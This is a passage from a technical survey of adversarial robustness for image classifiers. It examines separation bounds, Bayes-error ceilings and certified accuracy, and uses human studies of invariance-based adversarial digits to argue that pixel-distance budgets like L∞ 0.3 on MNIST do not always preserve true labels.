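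Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 3s and 7s from MNIST and to cats and horses from CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images per class. Under L∞, the MNIST bound is almost always zero until ε reaches 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. The CIFAR-10 bound rises above zero only when ε exceeds 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. Under L2, adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound, and the shortfall grew with ε. Training stopped converging when ε exceeded 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

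Yang and colleagues cite the zeros as further evidence that robustness and accuracy are compatible on these datasets. But at the standard budgets, the bound adds no information beyond the gaps. It depends on pairing images of different classes that lie within 2ε of each other, so it is zero when there are no such pairs. A bound computed from a sample also tends to be too low for the distribution, because the best classifier for a sample can fit its decision boundaries to those particular images. On average, the bound rises as the sample grows.

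#### Clouds and more classes

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of the same bound and found that it was still zero for CIFAR-10 cats and dogs at an L∞ budget of 40/255. They thought it unreasonable to expect any classifier to be perfect against so strong an attacker. To make the distribution more realistic, they replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud of the versions that random pixel noise of spread σ would produce. They then paired images from the two classes and calculated how much the clouds in each pair overlapped. With σ at half the mean distance between images of the two classes, the lower bound on error under an L2 budget of 3 is 0.25, compared with zero without the clouds.

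The clouds account for most of that error. For two clouds with centres D apart, the lowest possible robust error is

Q( (D/2 − ε) / σ )

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = D/2 and no attacker at all, this is Q(1), or about 0.16. The noise is also enormous. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 2.830 apart under L2, so half the mean distance must be above 1.4, while pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Noise of that size on every value would leave nothing recognisable of a photograph, so the figure of 0.25 is poor evidence about real ones.

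With more than two classes, matching images in pairs can undercount the unavoidable errors. If three balls from three classes share a point, a classifier must get at least two of the three images wrong, but pairing counts only one error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) describes how earlier work handled this by adding a constraint for every possible group of classes. Leaving out the larger groups saves computation and still gives a valid bound, though perhaps a lower one. The paper itself extends the bounds to other losses, including cross-entropy, which most training minimises. If the balls don't overlap, these bounds are also zero, because a classifier can give the right class a probability of 1 throughout each ball.

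### A distribution that forces a choice

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a distribution on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Each of these d features is nearly useless alone, but their average has the same sign as y more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d, which is 0.03 when d = 10,000.

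An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature so that its mean becomes −ηy. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has an accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 this bound is 19δ, so robust accuracy is at most 19% when accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when accuracy is 96%.

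The limit arises because the attack produces inputs that also occur without an attacker. After the attack, an example labelled +1 usually has a first feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. The same combination is found naturally in the 5% of −1 examples whose first feature is wrong. An accurate classifier must answer −1 on nearly all of those, so it will also answer −1 on the attacked examples, which are 19 times as common. The attacker has in effect made −1 the likelier label, so a budget of 2η does not preserve labels on this distribution.

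Yang and colleagues reply that the distribution is not separated. Normal variables can take any value and the first feature is sometimes wrong, so points of different classes can come arbitrarily close. They add that the theorem applies only to budgets of at least 2η, the distance between the class means, while the usual image budgets are small compared with the measured gaps.

Their description of the distribution is correct, but their measurements could not have detected the problem. In a sample from this distribution with d = 10,000, points of different classes would almost certainly all be more than 3 apart under L∞, at least 25 times the 0.12 that the budget requires. A dataset of such points would pass the same test that the photographs passed.

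Results on images that a network did not train on are better evidence. The network that Melis and colleagues trained is provably robust at ε = 0.3 on 93.98% of MNIST test images, so, allowing for sampling error, a conflict between accuracy and robustness can affect at most about 6.5% of digits from the same source. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best proven result covers only 35.84% of test images, so a conflict could affect a much larger share.

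Tsipras and colleagues anticipate the objection that people are both accurate and robust. They point out that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore.

### Ceilings from Bayes error

Bayes error is the error that no classifier can avoid, even without an attacker, because the same input can carry different labels. If 90% of the images identical to x are cats and 10% are dogs, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 10% of the time. In general,

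Bayes error = average over x of [ 1 − the probability of the likeliest class given x ]

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend the idea to robustness and derive an upper bound of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 2/255. Since the true distribution of photographs is unknown, they estimate it and calculate the unavoidable error from that estimate.

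1. For each class, they put a smooth bump of probability on every image and add up the bumps. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation.
2. They spread each class's probability evenly over the surrounding ε-balls, as if every image lent its label to its whole ball.
3. They assign each point in the image space to the class with the highest resulting density.
4. They count as lost all the probability at points whose own ε-ball reaches another class's territory. Everywhere else, they count the share that belongs to the less likely classes.

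The result looks plausible on Moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points that follow a known formula. The Bayes error is 8.54%, and a network reached a certified robust accuracy of 84.24%, just below the ceiling of 85.72%.

The calculation can nevertheless give a nonzero error when a classifier could avoid all errors. If one-pixel images always have brightness 0.40 in class A and 0.62 in class B, and ε is 0.1, a classifier with its border at 0.51 is correct throughout both balls. Step 2 spreads A from 0.30 to 0.50 and B from 0.52 to 0.72. Step 4 then discards everything between 0.42 and 0.60, because those points lie within 0.1 of both territories. The calculation loses 40% of the probability, although the lowest possible robust error is zero, because it uses the budget to move the images and then again to require a margin around the moved images.

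Double counting alone cannot explain the CIFAR-10 figure. The closest training images of different classes are 54 brightness steps apart, and a budget of 2/255 moves each image by 2 steps. Moving both closes only four of the 54 steps, so the images themselves would not overlap. The overlap must therefore come from the bumps used to estimate each class's density, and the ceiling depends on their width. Estimating a density over 3,072 values from a few thousand images per class is notoriously unreliable.

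#### Testing the ceiling

If the ceiling were valid, it would apply to every classifier, whether its robustness was measured with an attack or a proof. Attacks and proofs test the ceiling differently.

The highest robust accuracy measured by attack in Bunzel's survey is 75.28% at 8/255. The same network must be at least as robust at 2/255, because the 8/255 ball contains the 2/255 ball. Zhang and Sun's ceiling at 2/255 is 67.49%, and it would be lower still at 8/255 because it falls as ε grows. The attack result does not strictly refute this ceiling, because an attack can miss a successful change. But AutoAttack would have to have missed one on at least 7.8% of all test images, at four times the budget, which seems very unlikely.

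A certified robust accuracy above 67.49% would settle the question. In 2023, Zhang and Sun reported 62.84% as the best result. Randomised smoothing provides another kind of certificate. The classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, and the size of the majority determines an L2 radius within which the vote cannot change. These certificates hold only with high probability, because the method estimates the vote from a sample of copies.

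Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 moves an image by 0.435 in L2 distance, so a certificate with an L2 radius of 0.5 covers the whole L∞ ball of radius 2/255. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports certified accuracies of 81% at a radius of 0.25 and 63% at 0.5, each for the best network at that radius. The best accuracy at 0.435 must lie between those two figures, a range that includes the ceiling. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reported substantial further gains from using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as the classifier and combining it with smoothing. The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to what is possible on CIFAR-10.

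The limit also depends on requiring the classifier to be correct at every point in the ball. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, show that the limit rises if the classifier may be wrong on a small share of the ball, and keeps rising as that share grows.

### When a robust classifier must exist

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) replaces the smallest gap with a measure of how much of each class lies in a small part of the image space.

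They first prove a necessary condition. Scale the space to fit inside a ball of radius 1, and suppose that some classifier has a robust error of at most δ under an L2 budget of ε. Then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of its images must lie in a region with a volume of at most

C × exp(−nε)

where n is the number of pixel values and C is the volume of the territory in which the classifier names that class. To be robust, an image has to lie at least ε inside its class's territory, and in high dimensions nearly all the volume of any territory lies close to its surface. For CIFAR-10 and an L2 budget of 0.5, the factor exp(−nε) is roughly 10^−24.

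Concentration alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues add a condition on the distance between regions. If each class has a region that holds at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lies within 2ε of any other class's region, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This condition requires separation but allows exceptions. It also makes precise Yang and colleagues' reply that close pairs are rare, provided they are rare in the whole distribution and not just in a sample.

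In one of their examples, the classes touch, so the gap between them is zero. One class fills a small cap on a high-dimensional sphere, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. A classifier that draws its border slightly outside the cap fails only on points of the second class near that border, and in high dimensions there are almost none. Earlier theorems had suggested that nearly every input on such a sphere must have an adversarial example close by. Those theorems depend on the distribution being fairly flat, and they give no useful bound when so much of it is concentrated in a small cap.

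Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably concentrated too, partly because people classify them robustly. In doing so, they assume that people still see the original class after a change within the budget.

### Photographs on which people disagree

Zhang and Sun also answer the objection that real datasets are well separated. They argue that taking a photograph loses information, so a picture that looks like a cat may show a dog from behind. They cite CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which leaves the label uncertain for over a third of them.

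Such disagreement is a weak basis for a ceiling on benchmark scores. One dissenting answer, which may be a mistake, can make a label uncertain, but the benchmark scores each network's answer against a single fixed label. Zhang and Sun derive a second, stricter bound, under which no classifier can be robust at an image whose label is at all uncertain. Because over a third of the images have uncertain labels, that bound would keep robust accuracy below two thirds even if the attacker changed nothing.

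*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same human labels to estimate the best robust accuracy that classifiers with a given ordinary error rate can achieve. An attacker can succeed on any image within ε of one that the classifier gets wrong. The standard estimate is based on the set of errors of the required size that has the fewest images within ε, regardless of what the images show. Real classifiers tend to fail on images that people also find hard, so the newer method is limited to sets whose label uncertainty is at least a threshold, γ. This restriction can only lower the estimated limit or leave it unchanged, and setting γ = 0 gives the standard estimate.

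Images with the lowest uncertainty scores clearly show their class, while those with scores around 1.0 are hard for people to recognise. A few high-scoring images have a CIFAR-10 label that contradicts the human answers, which suggests they are mislabelled.

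## Small changes that turn one handwritten digit into another

To test whether an L∞ budget of 0.3 preserves the true labels of MNIST digits, researchers have to try to turn one digit into another within that budget and ask people to label the results. The large distances between MNIST classes don't show what people would see in the altered images, and neither does the fact that a network can be provably stable on most new digits at that budget.

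### From unlimited changes to a budget

An ordinary attack tries to change the network's answer while the true label stays the same. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) study the reverse, where the true label changes but the network's output stays the same. They call this an invariance-based adversarial example. The output can be the final answer or the values in some internal layer, and the change to the image can be of any size.

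In the extreme case, a classifier labels every image "3". No attack can change its output, so it is perfectly stable, but every image of another digit is an invariance-based adversarial example for it.

Accurate classifiers can have the same weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues use a toy problem in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, and is nearly 100% accurate on ordinary points. An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can enlarge the ten ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, which changes the true label without affecting the classifier's answer. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can change the answer while keeping the true label, by shrinking the 490 coordinates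 and enlarging the other ten to keep the point on that sphere. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so an evaluation that used only ordinary attacks, like the second, would miss the classifier's weakness on inner points.

The earliest attacks of this kind used invertible networks, whose internal values determine the input exactly, to construct images with different content but the same internal values, as Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) recount in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*.

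If only the final answer counts, unlimited changes make the attack trivial. Suppose a network misreads one ordinary 5 as a 3. Replacing any 3 with that 5 then counts as a successful attack, although all it reveals is an ordinary error. Tramèr and colleagues therefore add a budget. Starting from an image x that the network f classifies correctly, an ε-bounded invariance-based adversarial example is an image x* such that

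1. f(x*) = f(x),
2. O(x*) is neither O(x) nor ⊥, and
3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

If every change within the budget preserves the label, no image can meet both the second and third conditions. An image that meets both disproves the assumption for x, however networks classify it. The attack can therefore ignore networks and try only to change the digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues count it as successful if people see a new digit. This also saved them money, because they could collect human labels for one set of images and then test many networks on it.

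### How the attack builds an image

The attack needs a realistic digit of another class that lies close to the original. Searching the training set directly does not work well, because two people may write a 3 and an 8 that would nearly coincide if one of them were not tilted or a few pixels to the left. The attack therefore lines the digits up first:

1. Take a test digit x, say an 8, and collect the training digits with other labels.
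2. Make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, shearing it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. These changes should leave a digit's class alone.
3. Find the version closest to x under the chosen distance.
4. Change x so that it looks more like that version, within whatever limit applies.

The alignment takes minutes per image. Discarding the 20% least typical training digits beforehand made the attack succeed more often.

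#### Changing few pixels

Under L0, every changed pixel counts the same, however small the change, so the attack is designed to leave out changes that don't affect which digit people see. It first marks the pixels where the original and the aligned target differ by more than 0.5, then groups them into regions with a clustering algorithm. In an example that turns an 8 into a 3, only one of the three regions matters, the part of the loop that has to disappear. The other two reflect differences in handwriting.

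The attack tries every subset of the regions, so three regions give eight candidates. An image generator trained on digits scores each candidate by estimating how likely the image is to be an example of the new class, so people don't have to inspect them all. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average.

#### Changing every pixel a little

Under L∞, the attack can change all the pixels at once, so it has no need to choose among regions. It restricts the target classes to pairs that had produced convincing results (a 1 becomes a 7 or a 4) and moves each pixel towards its value in the target, by at most ε. For pixels that are fully black (0) or white (1), the results are:

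| Original pixel | Target pixel | Result at ε = 0.3 | Result at ε = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| white | white | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| white | black | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| black | white | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| black | black | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Strokes that should disappear only fade to light grey, and new strokes only reach dark grey. The remains of the old digit are brighter than the additions at any budget below 0.5. The attack should therefore be easier when the new digit mostly needs extra strokes, as when a 3 becomes an 8, than when it requires erasing old ones. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of classes easier to attack than others.

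The table also shows how a classifier can be so stable on MNIST. Jacobsen and colleagues describe one that turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black before a network classifies the result. This restores the original digit exactly in both of the last two columns. The classifier withstands nearly any L∞ change below 0.5 because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. But it also erases every grey stroke, including those that make people see a 4 instead of a 1.

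### What people saw

Tramèr and colleagues applied the attack to 100 random MNIST test digits under L0 and under L∞ at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. One of them also altered 50 random test digits by hand at each L∞ budget, using their own judgment of what would change the digit and an image editor that enforced the limit.

They then recruited 40 evaluators, who each labelled 100 digits, half unmodified and half drawn at random from the altered ones. An attack counts as successful if it passes their 70% threshold for a changed label. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty from testing so few digits.

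| Altered images | Number | People saw a new digit | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, automated | 100 | 55% | 45–64% |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 100 | 21% | 14–30% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 50 | 26% | 16–40% |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 100 | 37% | 28–47% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 50 | 88% | 76–94% |

An L∞ budget of 0.4 is large enough to change the true label of most digits, and a budget of 0.3 is large enough for a substantial minority. Apart from sampling error and evaluator mistakes, these figures are minimums, because the attacks can miss label changes. The automated attack evidently missed many at 0.4, since the person with the editor succeeded more than twice as often. The two methods did about equally well at 0.3, so either label changes are rarer at that budget or both methods are poor at finding them.

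The L0 attack had no fixed budget and instead changed as few pixels as it could. The successful images have a median of 25 changed pixels and a mean of 25.9, so only about half of them, or roughly 28 of the 100 digits, would fit a budget of 25. These changes are still smaller than the 47-pixel difference between the closest test and training digits of different classes.

#### Images without a clear majority

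The success rates in the table may be slightly higher than the 70% rule would give. The text of the 2020 paper reports that people switched labels on 55 of the 100 L0 images, kept the original on 34 and reached no consensus on 18, but these counts add up to 107. Jacobsen and colleagues, who published an earlier version of the same study, give 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100. For L∞ at 0.3, their text reports 14 changed labels and 74 unchanged ones, but their table gives a success rate of 21%.

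The most likely explanation is that 55 and 21 count the images on which a new digit only had to get the most votes. Both versions use this plurality rule to choose which images to test on networks, and the networks' scores are consistent with it. An undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the successful L0 images, which is 44 out of 55, but no whole number of images out of 48 gives 80%. If this explanation is right, the stricter 70% rule gives success rates of 48% for L0 and 14% for L∞ at 0.3, and the automated figure of 37% at 0.4 is probably a plurality count too. It is unclear whether the 88% for the hand-made images is also a plurality count, but only a large correction would change the conclusion at that budget.

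When evaluators reached no consensus on an image, its original label was no longer clearly right, whether the image fell between two digits or looked like no digit at all. At an epsilon of 0.3, this happened to 12 of 100 images. Another 14 took on a new label, so for 26 images, fewer than 70% of evaluators still agreed on the original label. Under L0, the total was 66 of 100. People agreed almost completely on the unmodified digits, so careless answers can't account for much of this.

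However, each altered image got few votes. The 40 evaluators gave 2,000 judgements on altered images in total, so if one panel labelled all of the 350 or more images in the 2020 study, each image received fewer than six on average. With five votes, an image needs four to pass the 70% threshold, so one person can decide the outcome. The resulting errors should partly cancel out over 100 images, but the label of any one image is less certain than "70% of 40 people" would suggest.

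One of the study's authors edited the hand-made images, so they depend on that person's skill. Other people labelled them, which limits the problem, because an author who wanted a high success rate still had to convince the labellers. A more skilled editor could only have raised that rate.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, reused the automated attack and had ten people label 500 of its images. They concluded that the algorithm does not label the images correctly and used the most common human answer instead. This is consistent with the success rates above, since many of the attack's images still show the original digit.

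### How networks label the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on the images in which most evaluators saw a new digit. The table shows the share of these images to which each network gave the same label as most evaluators.

| Network | L0 (55 images) | L∞ 0.3 (21 images) | L∞ 0.4 (37 images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
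| Adversarially trained, L2 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| L0 Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |

ABS (analysis by synthesis) classifies a digit by how well a generator for each class can reproduce it. Binary-ABS does the same after making every pixel black or white. L0 Sparse uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels. An asterisk marks changes that go beyond what the network's designers meant it to withstand.

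All the robust networks agree with people less often than the undefended one, as expected if they keep the original label. Binary-ABS, for example, keeps the original label on 60% of test digits under an ordinary attack at 0.4, which usually counts as a success. Of the 37 digits that people judged to have changed at that budget, it gave the new label to only 3.

At 0.3 the undefended network agreed with people on 7 of the 21 images and the adversarially trained one on none. If the two were equally good, there would be about a 1 in 64 chance that all seven images on which they differ would favour the same network. This is decent evidence that one is better, but 21 images are too few to estimate the size of the difference well.

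The choice of undefended network matters too. In the 2019 version of the study, the undefended network agreed with people on none of the images at 0.3. On the L0 images it scored 54%, slightly below ABS (58%) and the L∞-trained network (56%). The undefended network in the 2020 version is a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and only there do the robust networks all come out worse. (On the images at 0.3, ABS and L0 Sparse also went from 0% in the first version to 14% and 19% in the second.)

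#### Varying the training budget

In a fairer comparison, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one design against L∞ attacks and varied only the training budget, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Networks trained against L1 attacks (which limit the sum of all the pixel changes) showed the same pattern on the L0 images.

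Ordinary robustness depends on the training budget quite differently. The table shows the share of test digits that keep their original label under an ordinary attack:

| Training budget | Attack at 0.3 | Attack at 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

A network trained at 0.2 has almost no protection against an ordinary attack at 0.3, yet it still misses more of the label changes at 0.3 and above than an undefended network does. This result comes from the same few dozen images, and each image accounts for 3 to 5 percentage points, so the general trend is more reliable than any single step in it. The finding for budgets below 0.1 needs a larger test.

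Rauter and colleagues provide an independent check. They trained two networks of the same design, one normally and one against L∞ attacks at 0.3, and tested both on the 100 hand-made images. The normally trained network agreed with people on 80.0% of the images, and the adversarially trained one on 57.9%. These scores are higher than in the earlier table because they include images that people still read as the original digit. If the 100 images are the 50 made at each budget, people saw a new digit in 57 of them, and a network that never changed its answer would score about 43%. The adversarially trained network's score was much closer to 43% than the normally trained network's was.

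### A proof that guarantees mistakes

Certified networks give the clearest test of what happens when a budget is too large, because their answers provably stay constant.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) presents a method for training networks that are easy to certify. It combines simple interval limits with a tighter linear bound, which keeps the early stages of training stable. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, the verifier could not certify 12.06%, 12.59% and 12.74% of test digits for three variants of the method. These figures are the verified error, so certified robust accuracy is at least 87% for each variant. Their ordinary error was below 3%.

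Tramèr and colleagues ran a trained network from that work on all 100 automated images at 0.4, including those that people had still given the original label. The network gave 96 of them the original label and agreed with the human labels on 63%. (The paper's introduction gives 60%.) On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with the human labels on 12%.

People saw a new digit in 88% of the hand-made images and 37% of the automated ones. Measured against their labels, a network that always gave the original label would be 12% and 63% accurate, exactly the reported figures. The paper describes 12% as no better than chance, but the network was not guessing. It behaved almost as if the images had not changed, and its certificate is mathematically correct.

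#### A bound for any certified network

The same conclusion follows from two percentages, without running the network on a single altered image. Let C be the test digits on which the network is certified at 0.4, and let L be those whose ball contains an image that people assign to another digit. If C covers at least 87% of the test digits and L covers 88%, the two must overlap:

share in both C and L ≥ 87% + 88% − 100% = 75%

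For every digit in the overlap, the ball contains an image that people see as a different digit but that the network provably gives the original label. So for at least 75% of test digits, the network is wrong by human judgement somewhere in the ball. If human labels were the standard throughout the ball, the network's robust accuracy would be at most 25%.

The 88% comes from the 50 hand-altered digits and the 87% from the whole test set, so the calculation assumes that those 50 digits represent the whole set. The 95% interval for the 88% runs from 76% to 94%, which puts the bound between 63% and 81%. The calculation does not require the two properties to be independent. If they were, the overlap would be about 77%.

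For this particular network, the direct test is more informative than the bound, because it disagreed with people on 88% of the hand-made images. The bound is useful because it applies to any network. Here it is for other combinations, including the network of Melis and colleagues, which is certified on 93.98% of test digits at 0.3:

| Budget | Label changes | Share | Certified accuracy | Digits with a guaranteed mistake |
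| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% | 87% | at least 75% |
| 0.4 | automated | 37% | 87% | at least 24% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% | 93.98% | at least 20% |
| 0.3 | automated, 70% rule | 14% | 93.98% | at least 8% |

At 0.3, the most widely used MNIST budget, the network has no proof for 6.02% of digits. The strictest count of label changes at that budget is higher, even at the bottom of its 95% interval (about 8.5%). Some of the network's proofs therefore almost certainly cover images that people read as a different digit. The human study did not test L∞ changes of 0.1, so it gives no reason to doubt proofs at that budget.

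### Larger changes that networks ignore

More recent work has returned to changes with no size limit, mostly on photographs. It can help establish whether adversarial training makes networks ignore meaningful changes, but it cannot test whether a budget preserves labels.

Balasubramanian and colleagues built an attack that gradually changes one photograph towards another, for example a goose towards a Scottish terrier, while a network keeps classifying it as a goose with high confidence. At each step, the attack computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image would affect the network's confidence most. It takes the difference between the current image and the terrier, removes the part that lies along the gradient, and moves the image a short way along what is left. It then makes a slight correction to raise the confidence again.

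They tried this on ResNet-50 networks with five ImageNet photographs, using every pair as start and target. The final images are almost indistinguishable from the targets for both normally and adversarially trained networks. With the adversarially trained network, traces of the starting photograph sometimes remain. The network also stays confident along the straight line between the start and the final image.

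The final images look like the terrier, but the network classifies them as a goose, so they are much like ordinary adversarial examples made from the terrier. The new finding is that an unbroken path of images connects the two photographs, and the network's classifications are confident all along it. Balasubramanian and colleagues also report that in adversarially trained networks, the region where the classification stays constant extends well beyond the training budget, much as Tramèr and colleagues found on digits.

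*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) sets a minimum on the change to an image instead of a maximum. The attack must move the image at least a given L2 distance while the network still classifies it correctly, with the aim that people will no longer recognise it. In a pilot study, five people labelled CIFAR-10 images altered in this way, with "cannot tell" as an option. The network classified all of the images correctly.

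| L2 distance | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People correct | 85% | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| "Cannot tell" | 7% | 6% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |

People did no worse on CIFAR-10 images altered by two or five times the usual L2 budget of 0.5 than on the originals. This only weakly supports the budget, because each figure for altered images comes from only 12 to 23 judgements and the attack isn't designed to change what people see. At the largest distances, people mostly saw no class, so these images correspond to ⊥ and not to a new label. Random noise of the same size made the images about as hard for people to recognise.

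On MNIST, a second network still recognised 94% of the most heavily altered digits, so this attack seems to leave digits largely intact. The attack on digits in the human study had the opposite aim, to make a different digit visible with as little change as possible.

Under Borji's attack, the prediction of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 45% robust accuracy did not change on any altered image. The same was true of the undefended network, so adversarial training cannot be the only cause of excessive invariance.

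Robust training may even reduce the problem far from the original image. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for varied images that a network treats as equivalent and showed them to people. They recognised the images found for a robust network significantly more often than those found for a standard one. Tramèr and colleagues cite a similar result, that images of different classes with nearly the same scores are hard to find for a robust network. They consider this compatible with their own findings because it concerns a network's internal values and changes of any size.

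## Why separated classes do not guarantee preserved labels

On MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3, training digits of different classes lie more than 2ε apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for them. Yet when some digits are altered within that budget, people read them as different digits. Both findings can hold because separation is measured only between images in the dataset, while people can also label images outside it, including the altered digits.

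The argument from separation goes as follows:

1. Any two images of different classes in the dataset are more than 2ε apart.
2. If so, some classifier gives every image in the dataset its own label throughout its ε-ball.
3. That classifier has 100% accuracy and 100% robust accuracy on the dataset.

The argument from the human studies has a different starting point:

1. For some image x in the dataset, people assign an image x* within ε of x to another class.
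2. The true label of x* is the class people see in it.
3. A classifier that keeps the label of x throughout the ball is therefore wrong about x*.

The premises of the two arguments do not contradict each other. In Yang and colleagues' theorem, a class consists of the images that the data distribution can produce. Tramèr and colleagues use an oracle that labels a larger set, and they state that the data distribution covers only part of it. Adding x* to the dataset with the label people give it would make the first premise of the argument from separation false, because x and x* would have different labels and lie at most ε apart.

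### An example with one pixel

Suppose every image is a single pixel. Half of the images in the dataset are black (0), with the label "dark", and half are white (1), with the label "light". People call a pixel dark if its brightness is below 0.2 and light otherwise. The budget is 0.3.

The classes are 1 apart and 2ε is 0.6, so the dataset passes the separation test by a wider margin than MNIST does at the same budget. Yang and colleagues' construction gives a classifier with its threshold at 0.5. This classifier labels pixels from 0 to 0.3 "dark" and pixels from 0.7 to 1 "light", so its robust accuracy is 100%. But between 0.2 and 0.3, it labels pixels "dark" that people see as light.

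A classifier that matches human judgement, with its threshold at 0.2, has a robust accuracy of 50%. An attacker can brighten any black pixel to 0.25, where the correct answer, "light", counts as an error. Any classifier with perfect robust accuracy has to answer "dark" all the way to 0.3, so it must disagree with people between 0.2 and 0.3. At a budget of 0.15 this conflict disappears, and both thresholds have perfect robust accuracy.

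The separation between classes gives only an upper bound on the label-changing distance ε\*(x). Changing x into the nearest image of another class changes its label, so ε\*(x) cannot exceed the distance to that image. In the example, this bound is 1 for both images, but ε\*(x) is 0.2 for the black image and 0.8 for the white one. On CIFAR-10, a test image is on average about 15 times the usual budget away from the nearest training image of another class, but the average label-changing distance could be anywhere below that.

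Separation is still necessary for preserved labels. The oracle gives each image a single label, so it must contradict at least one ball's label wherever balls of different classes overlap. Some MNIST labels therefore cannot be preserved under an L∞ budget of 0.4 or the usual L2 and L0 budgets, whatever a human study finds. Passing the separation test rules out only failures caused by such overlap.

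### Distances that do not match perception

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between pixel distances and what people see. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, every image of x's class is closer to x than any image of another class.

The one-pixel example is already misaligned. A dark pixel of brightness 0.15 is closer to a light pixel of brightness 0.2 (0.05 away) than to another dark pixel of brightness 0 (0.15 away).

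To see what this does to a budget, add a second pixel that people ignore, and start from (0, 0), which is dark:

- (0, 1) is still dark, although it is 1 away under L∞.
- (0.2, 0) is light, although it is only 0.2 away.

A classifier that is robust at (0, 0) with a budget below 0.2 can still get (0, 1) wrong, which makes it too sensitive to a change that leaves the true label intact. If the budget is 0.2 or more, a robust classifier must label (0.2, 0) dark and is therefore too invariant, because the true label has changed there. The same problem occurs in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which a change of L2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

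#### Why nobody can simply choose a better distance

A distance aligned with the oracle would remove the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

1. Choose one labelled example of each digit, ten in all.
2. For any new digit, the example of its own class is closer than the other nine, by the definition of alignment.
3. Giving each new digit the label of the nearest example therefore classifies every digit correctly.

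Conversely, a perfect classifier lets us define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes. Under any budget below 1, the attacker can make any change that preserves the class, and no others, so being robust just means classifying every image correctly.

#### How much the lemma proves

Alignment is a far stronger condition than a budget needs to preserve labels. Every 3, however somebody writes, shifts or shades it, would have to be closer to every other 3 than to any 8. A small enough budget can preserve labels even when the distance is badly misaligned, as 0.15 does in the example.

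The trade-off is also asymmetric. If ε is at least ε\*(x), a classifier that is robust at x must get the nearest label change wrong. If ε is smaller, a robust classifier may still get larger, label-preserving changes wrong, but it doesn't have to. The oracle, for example, is robust at that budget and makes no mistakes inside or outside the ball.

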